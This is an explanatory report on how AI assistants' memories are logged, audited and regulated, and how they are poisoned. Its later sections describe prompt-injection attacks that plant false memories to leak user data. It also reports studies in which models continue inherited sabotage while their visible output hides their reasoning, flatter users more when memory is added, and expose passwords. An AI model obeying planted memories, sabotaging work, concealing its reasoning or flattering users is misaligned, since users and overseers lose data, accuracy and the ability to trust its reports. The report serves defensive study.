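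On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". VentureBeat reported that this included chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data it would normally delete to meet privacy obligations. OpenAI also kept temporary chats. The order also covered data from developers using OpenAI's models through its API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. OpenAI didn't tell users about the order until 5 June.

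OpenAI called the order an overreach and challenged it, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). Deleting a chat could still remove it from the user's history, but the order required OpenAI to keep a separate copy.

Wang ended the broad obligation with a new order on 9 October, after OpenAI and the news organisations reached an agreement, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported. OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats from 26 September onwards, except for certain accounts. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it still had to keep the data it had already preserved, unless that data came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

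OpenAI said it had locked away the remaining data, which dated from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could access it, and OpenAI could use it only to meet legal obligations. If a user in Chicago deleted a chat in June 2025, a copy might therefore have remained in that archive after the order ended. The agreement didn't require OpenAI to keep deleted chats from a user in Paris.

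## What is logged when a memory is written, used or removed?

OpenAI built that archive because a court ordered it to. Without such an order, companies decide what to record about memory, and their choices differ widely. These differences matter most after a mistake, when someone has to find out what an assistant remembered on a particular day and where the memory came from.

A log could record four events: a memory is written, a later session loads its text into the context window, the memory influences an answer or action, and a person, agent or background process changes or deletes it. Current products log writing and deletion more often than loading, and none of those discussed here directly records a memory's influence.

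### Memory versions in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's platform for enterprise agents keeps the fullest record. Each time anyone changes a memory, the platform stores a snapshot that nobody can edit, called a memory version. According to Anthropic's December 2026 description of the system, the version identifies the agent's session if an agent made the change. The company running the agent can list the versions and read the full text of each. Developers undo a change by copying the old text back.

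Versions belong to the store, so they remain after someone deletes the memory. This is useful because an agent with write access can delete its own notes. If it saves a bad rule, acts on it and then deletes it, the record still contains both the rule and the deletion.

Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days after the change, and keeps recent versions longer while the memory still exists. Deleting the memory appears to end that extension. If an agent deletes a six-month-old note, the version containing its text is already past 30 days and could disappear soon afterwards. Deleting a whole store removes all its versions at once. A company that wants a longer history has to export it.

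A company may need to remove text from the history, for example because an agent saved a password or a customer asks for erasure. Redaction removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who made the change and when. The company can't redact the current version of a live memory, so it has to overwrite or delete the memory first. After redaction, an investigator could tell that a particular session changed a customer's file at 14:05 on 3 November, but not what the agent wrote.

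Each time an agent opens a memory, the tool call and its result also appear in the session's event stream, a running record of what the agent did. Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, so a transcript can still contain a memory's text after the memory's versions have expired.

A separate log, the Activity Feed, covers the whole organisation and keeps events for six years, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. Logging starts only when the organisation first enables the Compliance API, Anthropic's interface for audits, so most earlier events are missing. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists events for creating, updating and deleting an agent's memories, redacting old versions, and starting or cancelling a dreaming run, but none for reading a memory. Years later, a company may still be able to show that a memory changed, even if it no longer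 has the old text.

The feed also covers Claude Code memory shared with a team or synced to Anthropic's servers, so it presumably doesn't log notes that stay on a developer's machine. It logs requests to the Compliance API and any access to customer data by Anthropic employees, which gives the customer some record of who has looked at its data.

Anthropic warns that the feed may attribute a change to a user when Anthropic's own software made it on that user's behalf, such as by migrating memories to a new system. An investigator who relied on the name alone could therefore blame an employee for a migration. IP addresses usually help identify who made a change, but the feed currently shows 0.0.0.0 for all of these memory events.

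### Amazon's customers have to set up their own record

AWS offers similar information about memory in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, but the customer has to collect it. Since 12 March 2026, the platform has been able to send notifications of memory changes to a data stream in the customer's account, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory* (AWS, 2026). How long the notifications are kept depends on where the customer stores them.

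AWS's *Memory record streaming* describes events for creating, updating and deleting long-term records. The events also cover changes that the background process makes without anyone requesting them, such as removing a duplicate. The customer chooses whether creation and update events include the memory's text. Deletion events identify only the record and the memory resource it belonged to, so the customer needs an earlier copy to see what a deleted record contained.

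The standard fields in these events don't identify the session that a memory came from. Another set of logs does, but customers get those logs only if they add monitoring code to their agents. According to AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data*, the extraction logs include the session, the actor and the number of memories extracted. An investigator may have to match these logs with the change events by time and namespace.

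AWS presents its traces, which follow a request through the system, as a way to connect events with the memories they generate or access. But the trace entry for a retrieval gives only the memory resource and namespace searched, not the records returned. Unless the developer's own code saves the results, the company running the agent may know that it searched a customer's memories without knowing which ones reached the model.

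### What an employer can read

Anthropic logs much less about the memory in Claude's chat app. On Enterprise plans, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their own memories. Owners can see those memories only through data exports. Anthropic says Enterprise customers can also use the Compliance API to retrieve chats and the transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code, which include tool calls.

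Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs, gives employers more access to memories but little record of what happened to them. In May 2026, when Copilot's memory was in preview, Microsoft said that memory actions created no entries in the audit log of Purview, its compliance system. Purview does log conversations with Copilot, and Microsoft says it keeps those entries for 180 days by default. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the entries show the time, the user and the application, but not the text of the prompt or the answer.

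Administrators can find Copilot's memories with eDiscovery, a set of tools for collecting evidence in legal cases, and can export and delete them. Copilot stores the memories as contact cards in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, so a search can return "prefers short summaries" alongside the employee's real contacts. The search doesn't cover custom instructions, but administrators can access temporary chats in the same way as ordinary ones.

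As of May 2026, a legal hold didn't preserve Copilot memories. A hold normally keeps material relevant to a case even if an employee tries to delete it. A company could therefore preserve an employee's emails and prompts while the employee deleted the memories made from them. If the employee deleted every chat containing a fact, Copilot also removed that fact within seven days from its chat-history memory, which held details inferred from chats.

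That August, Microsoft (2026) was developing a fix that would let administrators retain old versions of memories for investigations, with release planned for September. In a notice about the wider release of chat-history memory, due to begin in mid-September, Microsoft said administrators' existing controls would stay the same.

It has become harder to tell whether workspace owners can audit ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) listed memories among the time-stamped records that owners could audit. OpenAI replaced its system for retrieving conversations during 2026, and its *Compliance API documentation* now mentions logs of messages, sign-ins, administrative changes and apps, but not memories. Nobody can alter these logs. Authorised administrators can read them for 30 days and have to download them to keep them longer.

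GitHub says administrators can export Copilot preferences for auditing, but it did not announce any record of when agents used those preferences. GitHub also separates memories according to who pays for the licence, so a company's export presumably leaves out anything Copilot stored under a developer's personal subscription.

### What the user can read

Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT comes closest to recording what influenced an answer, because it lists some of the sources under the answer. Some plans also have a version history for saved memories. OpenAI keeps a log of deleted saved memories for safety and debugging.

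If a user turns memory off before starting a chat in Claude's app, a crossed-out icon stays beside the chat's title. A user who later finds an odd answer in that chat can then rule out saved memories as the cause. Claude's list of topics and Gemini's memory summary show only current memories, so users can't check them to see what an instance had in its context a month ago.

| Product and date | Record of writing and changes | Record of loading | Kept for | Who can read it |
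|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, December 2026 | Text, time and session of each change | Each memory file the agent opens | Versions: at least 30 days. Transcripts: until the customer deletes them | The company running the agent |
| Amazon AgentCore, June 2026 | Change events, if the customer sets up a stream | The namespace searched, if the customer adds tracing | As long as the customer chooses | The customer |
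| Claude chat memory on Enterprise plans, December 2026 | The owner's on-off switch, but not members' edits | Searches of past chats | No period given for the switch | Owners see the switch; members see their searches |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, May 2026 | None in the audit log | Conversations, but no memory actions | 180 days by default | Administrators, who can also search current memories |
| GitHub Copilot preferences, June 2026 | Export of saved preferences | None announced | No period given | Administrators |
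| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Version history on some plans; log of deleted saved memories | Partial list of sources | Deletion log: up to 30 days | The user sees versions and sources; OpenAI keeps the deletion log |

### Tracing a wrong refund

Suppose a clothing shop's agent refunds €180 for a coat on 9 November 2026, 45 days after delivery, although the shop's limit for refunds is 30 days. On 1 December, an investigator tries to find out what happened.

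If the shop runs the agent on Claude Managed Agents, the investigator starts with the transcript from 9 November. It shows that the agent opened `returns.md` and read the line "Customers have 60 days to return clothing." The version history shows that the agent added the line during a session on 12 October. That session's transcript shows that the agent copied it from an old policy document still in the shop's shared folder.

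The investigator can now correct the memory and remove the document, so no other agent copies the mistake. They can also search the other transcripts to find every session that opened `returns.md` while it was wrong, which gives the shop a list of refunds to check.

This would have been harder if someone had deleted the memory on 10 November. The version from 12 October would have been 50 days old by the time of the investigation and might have been gone. The refund transcript would still have contained the wrong line, but the investigator would have needed the Activity Feed or a search through October's transcripts to find where it came from.

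Suppose the shop has no such agent, and an employee, Priya, handles returns with Claude Cowork. In October she pasted the old policy into a chat, and Claude saved the 60-day limit to her memory. Cowork used that limit for the refund on 9 November. When a colleague complained, Priya corrected the memory to 30 days.

The investigator can retrieve the Cowork transcript and see the refund. Anthropic says these transcripts include prompts, responses and tool calls, but doesn't mention memories loaded by the software. An export of Priya's memory shows a limit of 30 days, and no log shows that she changed it. On their own, these records wrongly suggest that Claude had the correct limit and ignored it. The shop might then rewrite Claude's instructions or change models while leaving the old policy in circulation. Priya could explain what happened, and the October chat would support her if it still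 exists.

### Loading a memory isn't the same as acting on it

Even when this case is well logged, the log doesn't show whether the memory caused the refund. The agent read that customers had 60 days and then approved a refund after 45, but it might have approved it even without the memory. The customer's message might have claimed that a shop assistant promised an extension, or the system prompt might have told the agent to be generous to regular customers.

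To test this, the shop could rerun the session without the line about 60 days, with everything else unchanged. In the earlier notation, it would compare f(x, m) with f(x, m′), where m′ is the memory store without that line. It would need several runs of each because the model's output varies.

Suppose the agent gives the refund in 18 of 20 runs with the line and 3 of 20 without it. If those rates are accurate, at least 15 of the 18 refunds depended on the memory, because at most 3 would have happened anyway. If the agent gives the refund in 17 of 20 runs without the line, the memory made little difference. The log from 9 November would look the same in both cases.

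For a rerun like this, the shop needs the memory's log entry, the full input, the other memories in the context and the same version of the model. It also has to replay the results from the agent's tools, since the customer's account will have changed since November. Without the memory, the agent may ask for information that it didn't request in the first session, and the shop will have no recorded result to give it.

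Removing one memory at a time can also hide a cause. If a second file also contained the 60-day limit, the agent might still give the refund when either file is removed alone, but refuse when both are removed. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't establish the cause, because the model produces its explanation from the same transcript the investigator already has, and a plausible reason may not be the actual one.

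ChatGPT's list of sources may be incomplete, so a memory that isn't on it may still have had an effect.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 will require both to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

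These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope reported. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

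An agent that ranks job applicants would generally fall into that category, but a chatbot wouldn't just because it remembers someone's diet. Suppose the agent has saved the note "Applicants from this agency usually leave within a year." The note could lower the ranking of everyone the agency sends, so writing it and loading it both seem relevant to identifying a risk.

The Act's logging articles don't mention memory, however, and they give a detailed list of minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A provider could argue that recording each application and ranking is enough. That record would be weak in this case because it would omit the note that may have caused the low rankings. The more natural reading is that the logging duty covers memory when it can affect a high-risk decision, but regulators and courts could interpret it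 differently.

The 30-day guarantee for memory versions in Claude Managed Agents and the 30-day period for ChatGPT's compliance logs are both shorter than the six-month minimum. A company that relied on either one for a high-risk system's required records would have to export them before the 30 days ended.

### Privacy and oversight

A full log of an assistant's memories about someone is another copy of those memories. If an employee deletes the memory that she plans to leave her job, the deletion protects her much less if her employer can open last week's version. European data protection law favours limited logging, since it requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Heavy logging could also lead employees to work in personal accounts, where the employer has no record.

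The case for fuller logs is strongest when a memory can affect people who have no access to it. The shop's customers, for example, couldn't have known about `returns.md` or corrected it. Investigators also can't rely on users to remember when a memory was saved, since ChatGPT seems to have saved most memories without being asked and users may not have noticed.

The case for oversight seems stronger for a shared store that agents use to issue refunds, and redaction can deal with much of the personal data. An employer has little need for a history of a memory that only changes the tone of one person's chats. Cowork is harder to classify because it uses an employee's personal memory to take actions in company systems. Anthropic has kept the limited chat-style record for Cowork, which protects Priya's privacy but leaves her employer with misleading evidence.

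The software might protect both interests if, for each session, it logged the time and a hash of every memory it loaded, instead of the text. The hash from 9 November wouldn't match the memory in the December export, so the investigator would know that the text had changed but couldn't read the old version. An ordinary hash wouldn't protect short, sensitive facts, because an employer could hash guesses such as "is pregnant" and look for a match. The provider would have to add a secret key to the calculation and keep it from the employer.

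## What happens when an outsider plants a false memory?

The clothing shop's wrong refund came from an old policy document that nobody had removed. An outsider could cause the same refund on purpose by getting the agent to read and save a false returns policy. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The assistant reads text that the attacker controls, such as a web page, file or email, and saves part of it to memory. A later session then loads that text as if it came from the user or the company.

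The attacker's text reaches the write rule g as part of the first session's transcript, so it can affect the second session's output even if the user types only an ordinary question.

Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text change what a model does, existed before assistants had memory. In a stateless system, closing the session ends the attack because the hostile text disappears with the context window. A planted memory outlasts the session and can keep affecting answers until someone finds it, even if the attacker has taken down the original web page and the user has deleted the chat.

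In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step of this attack separately. They ran 700 tests using news articles, code, legal filings and other documents that contained hidden instructions to save false memories. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour.

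### Public cases since 2024

In May 2024, about three months after OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that outside text could plant false memories in it. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. In it, a website planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed in later chats, along with ChatGPT's replies.

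That September, OpenAI blocked the route the app had used to leak the data, but websites could still plant memories. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a shared file again gave ChatGPT a lasting instruction to leak data. Blocking one route doesn't remove the planted instruction, which could still leak data if someone finds another route.

When Rehberger tested Google's Gemini in late 2024, it had a partial defence: it generally didn't save memories while processing an untrusted document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how a document could make Gemini treat the user's next ordinary reply as a request to save something. In his test, Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, and hadn't committed to a fix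 when he published in 2025.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant it had built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, an enterprise platform. The assistant summarised each session for later use, and *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes how a malicious web page got hostile instructions into the summary. In later sessions, the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. The first conversation looked normal because the instructions affected only the summary. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who had submitted the link.

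The researchers didn't consider this a flaw in Bedrock itself, and they had left Amazon's optional guardrails off. Amazon replied that turning on its filter for prompt attacks provides effective protection.

Ordinary businesses have also tried to plant memories outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that 31 companies in 14 industries had hidden memory instructions behind links, typically buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one produced a summary, but also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 versions of these instructions in 60 days of email traffic, including some from health and finance sites and one from a security vendor.

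Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, not how many memories were altered. Success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot, including filters for known attacks and measures to separate user instructions from outside content. It could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours.

Coding agents are exposed in another way because they install and run software. In 2026, Cisco showed that once a developer approved the installation of a malicious software package, the package could rewrite Claude Code's memory for every project on the developer's machine. Claude then recommended storing a secret access key in the project's shared code and gave no security warning. The changes survived a restart.

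The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as high-priority instructions. Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50, and a Cisco researcher called this the right fix in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. But Claude Code still loads memory into the context, so a false note can still mislead it.

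Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A package that can run code could do worse than edit notes, but a developer who later removes the package may not think to check the notes.

As of November 2026, attackers weren't using memory poisoning widely, and most demonstrations came from researchers, according to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. Published success rates may also overstate how well the attacks work in everyday use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that one well-known attack planted more than 95% of its false records, but under idealised conditions.

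### Blaming the model for a planted document

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines how a planted document can make a sound model look faulty. In the paper's system, one agent retrieves company policies, a second summarises them and a third writes a business report. The three agents share a memory containing 90 genuine documents, and their outputs go back into it after each session.

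The attacker can only upload a document. It looks like a normal compliance policy but leads the agents to include customer numbers, patient numbers or similar identifiers that the real rules forbid.

The researchers tested 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. They measured how many of the three agents' outputs contained a forbidden identifier, first without the planted document and then with it:

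effect = rate with the document − rate without it

Five documents had no effect because the main model included the identifiers anyway. The other 65 had an average effect of 0.69, or about two of the three outputs. Four other models averaged between 0.51 and 0.64. All five models were small and open, and they ran in a system built from open-source parts, so these rates may not apply to the commercial platforms.

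In a longer test, the researchers ran 14 of the more effective documents with four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a forbidden identifier had fallen to about a fifth of its starting level. It was still at that level after 20 sessions, although the attacker had done nothing more.

Two safety classifiers, including one trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged none of the 65 effective documents or the reports based on them. According to the paper's summary, the same was true of all four classifiers tested, but the results show that the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports.

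The researchers then used three existing methods to find the cause of the agent's failure in 64 cases of confirmed harm. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's headline claim, that the attribution system identified the model as the cause every time, is therefore true of only one method.

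Ahad and colleagues also argue mathematically that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. In the earlier notation, a bad output y could come from a fault in f or from a false entry in m. For their proof, they assume that nothing in the log distinguishes the planted policy from harmless text, because no classifier flagged it. But an investigator could get more evidence by reading the document, or by removing it and rerunning the session. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

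The result still matters when investigating incidents, because retraining or replacing the model doesn't remove the document from memory. Investigators should copy the memory before changing anything, then rerun the session without the suspect entries, as in the refund example. If the behaviour continues with an empty memory, they have more reason to suspect the model or its instructions.

Ahad and colleagues automated this test by removing one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often. The automated test identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the other three cases, the model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. The researchers attribute this to medical vocabulary that had built up in the stored outputs. A clean-up may therefore have to cover both the planted document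 and whatever the agents wrote after the attack.

Investigators may also have to look back well before the session that caused harm. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's article in Homeland Security Newswire, describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. In some, each step looked normal until the effect appeared in a later interaction.

It isn't clear how often companies make this mistake. Ahad and colleagues cite the 31 companies Microsoft identified as organisations caught in a cycle of retraining, but those companies were the ones planting the memories.

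### What each defence stops and misses

Filters that look for hostile instructions are poor at catching plausible false memories. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested one that caught 83% of hidden prompt injections but refused none of 360 planted memories. The likely reason, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), is that such a memory looks like a valid fact or policy and contains no command to detect. Other defences therefore restrict who can write to memory, or check where a memory came from and what supports it.

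In its 2026 documentation for Managed Agents, Anthropic recommends read-only access for any memory store the agent doesn't need to change. When an agent handles web pages, user prompts or the output of outside tools, a successful prompt injection could write malicious content to a writable store. Anthropic warns that "later sessions then read that content as trusted memory."

Making a memory store read-only for agents stops even a completely fooled model from writing to it, but a person or another program can still add a false document. In the misattribution study, the attacker used the normal upload system, so read-only access for the agents wouldn't have kept the document out. An agent that has to learn from its work also needs a store it can write to, and that store remains exposed.

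Asking the user before each save would prevent many silent saves. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) has 108 test cases in which an attack succeeds only if a single email plants a memory in a personal agent and the agent's reply doesn't reveal it. The confirmation request has to be separate from the conversation and show the exact text to be saved, since Gemini treated an ordinary reply as permission. Even then, a user may approve a believable falsehood, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask.

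Asking users to approve each saved memory might be manageable, since people with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 each. Approval is harder with background synthesis, because few users would check every sentence of a rewritten summary. According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint proposes asking users only when a new memory contradicts an old one, and giving extra weight to sensitive subjects such as bank details. Checking for contradictions would miss a lie on a new subject, because there would be no older memory for it to contradict.

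**Marking the origin.** Software can label each memory with its source, so that a claim from a web page doesn't later pass for something the user typed. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows why the text alone is a poor guide, since a confident-sounding lie can earn a high trust score. Its method uses the lower of two scores:

trust = min(origin score, content score)

If a web page scores 0.2 for origin and its text scores 0.9 for content, the memory gets 0.2.

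A label helps only if the software uses it well. *Utility Under Attack* tested a system that added a score for origin when ranking memories in a search. In one test, the added score worked no better than no defence. It could also push an outside memory so far below a moderately similar trusted one that the agent would never retrieve it, even if it was true. Ahad and colleagues had more success with software that labelled outside documents and removed any instructions in them about which data to include. It blocked 107 of 110 attacks, though they concede that an attacker could evade it by rewording the instructions.

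Labels can also disappear when a model rewrites memory. If an agent summarises an outside document in its own notes, the summary may look like internal knowledge. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the label in the platform's records, where the model's rewriting can't change it. This is harder with dreaming, which merges material from many sessions. Giving a merged entry the trust level of its least reliable source would be safe, but one web page could then downgrade a lot of good information.

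GitHub's citation check can catch a planted memory that contradicts the code it cites. But if the source is fraudulent, a false memory that matches it will pass the check. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore requires either support from at least two independent, trusted sources before a memory gains authority over an agent's actions, or the user's fresh approval for the particular action. A company's internal register and a confirmation from its bank would count as two sources, but two copies of one web page wouldn't. True information with only one outside source also has to wait for approval.

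*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that some defences act later, just before a memory affects a decision. The clothing shop could let its agent use any memory to draft a reply, but have separate software check each refund against the official policy before paying it. The false 60-day limit could then stay in memory without costing the shop money. This works for payments and other actions that software can block, but it does much less against the memories Microsoft found, which influence the user through the assistant's advice.

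## Does ordinary accumulated memory change how a model behaves?

Memory can change an assistant's behaviour even when nobody has tampered with that memory. Researchers usually test a model's safety with an empty memory or within a single task, but people use it for months while its memory grows. In the earlier notation, these tests measure f(x, m₁) with m₁ empty, while a user in the two-hundredth session gets f(x, m₂₀₀). Experiments since 2025 suggest that these outputs can differ noticeably, although most tested research systems or developer tools, not the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

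### Asking the same questions as memory grows

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for safety failures that come from harmless use alone, which they call temporal memory contamination. In one example, an office assistant at a medical practice stores notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication, and the assistant includes Patient A's details in its reply.

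A growing count of failures doesn't by itself show that memory caused them. The researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 real emails from a mailbox at Enron, covering the 20 months in which the energy company approached collapse. Failures accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions to an agent, then gave it 40 test requests. The agent could read its memory during the test but couldn't save anything to it. They then rebuilt the memory from the first 400 interactions, gave the same 40 requests, and so on. The same model also answered each request with no memory. A failure counted as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the software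 had retrieved.

The study used five streams of work. Three consisted of office work from a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar and the Enron mailboxes. The two simulations had about 4,000 interactions each. The researchers compared eight memory designs on these three office streams. The other two streams came from agents that do a developer's routine tasks.

### How much the failures rose

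On the simulated office streams, the designs that kept information longest and searched it most broadly eventually failed on about 30% to 50% of the test requests. A design that favoured recent items kept failing on roughly 10% to 20%, however much history had built up. Failure rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 5% to 15%, but also rose as memory accumulated.

Shuffling the order of past interactions left most of the increase in place, so the main cause was how much the agent had stored.

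Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to fail more than those that retrieved the original text. In one case, an agent read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and stored the amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent replied, "You will receive £20,000," a figure no email had promised.

The main test set contained requests that had already caused a failure in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

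The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, also overcounted failures. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a person check 855 pairs of replies. The judge had labelled 161 of them as memory-induced failures, and the person agreed with 81 of those labels. The failure labels were right 62% of the time on the medical stream and 29% on the registrar stream. At those rates, a reported failure rate of 40% would fall to about 25% and 12%, respectively.

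The researchers argue that these errors raise every measurement equally and so can't create an upward trend. That seems reasonable for most of the errors, such as flagging normal office procedure. It is less certain for the 26 cases in which the judge mistook someone's own data for another person's, because a fuller memory may give the judge more chances to make that mistake. The Enron results are more trustworthy in this respect, since the judge made only three false accusations in the 186 pairs checked.

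The tests on developer agents didn't need a judge, because the researchers planted unique strings in place of passwords and checked whether the agent exposed them. The agents ran on OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms for agents that run on a user's computer and keep their memories as plain text files, much as Claude Code does. In each test, the agent's memory contained a note it had written about how to do a job, such as checking that a service was running. Following the note carelessly would reveal a password. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work to the memory.

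With no added material, none of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a password. With the full 20,000 tokens, each combination exposed passwords in 2 to 7 of the 20 tests, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 2 tests on OpenClaw and 6 on SecLaw, so the software around a model can matter a lot.

Twenty tests per combination is a small sample, but the rise in all seven is hard to dismiss. The cause is less clear. The longer memory may have drawn attention away from safety instructions, or the routine notes about settings and services may have made handling passwords seem normal. Adding the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate these explanations.

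### Inheriting another agent's misconduct

In those tests, the agent followed a careless note. A well-behaved model might also find evidence of deliberate misconduct in its notes and continue that misconduct, which would be more serious.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, recommends testing whether harmful aims could spread between instances of a model after release. It suggests that a model might adopt such an aim only in rare situations that testing before release never produces, then pass it to other instances through shared code or altered memory files. The argument contains no measurements, and Redwood considers this kind of spread still quite unlikely with current models because they are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

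The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured something close to the effect of ordinary accumulated memory on behavior. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which Claude models worked as research agents inside a simulated AI company. None began sabotaging the research unprompted. The institute then had a separate model produce realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage its work, cut them off partway, and gave them to the Claude models as their own task history.

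Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage already reasoned about in its inherited history, its visible output didn't match its reasoning, so a colleague who read only the output could have taken the work for honest. Such mismatches occurred in 5% to 8% of cases for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

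UK AISI also found that every model could distinguish these scenarios from real use when asked, so the models might behave differently in a real company. The 0% to 7% results cover inherited task histories, which show the earlier reasoning and actions in detail. A memory note is usually much shorter and may contain only a conclusion, such as "skip the slow safety check on this project". Researchers have proposed testing models with contaminated memory files and handover summaries, but the existing results don't show how models would respond to them. A model might be more likely to ignore a short note, or more likely to rely on it because it contains no sign of bad intent.

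Some evidence suggests that text passed to an agent can affect its behaviour even when it looks harmless. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents given summaries of toxic exchanges gave more toxic replies than agents given comparable neutral summaries, even though a toxicity filter had rated the summaries of toxic exchanges as safe. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples of bad conduct in the context could lead models from four families to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions, with no change to the weights. However, they chose the examples for the experiment, and an ordinary user's memory is unlikely to contain such a concentrated set.

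### Does remembering a user make a model more flattering?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a user makes this worse. Over two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

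Each model answered without context, with a student's full chats, and with a memory profile that software distilled from those chats. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
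| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, machine-written conversations raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.1's results suggest that a model can receive a user's history without becoming more flattering.

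Memory can also affect answers to factual questions. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. They compared the full chat history with three commercial memory systems for developers, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

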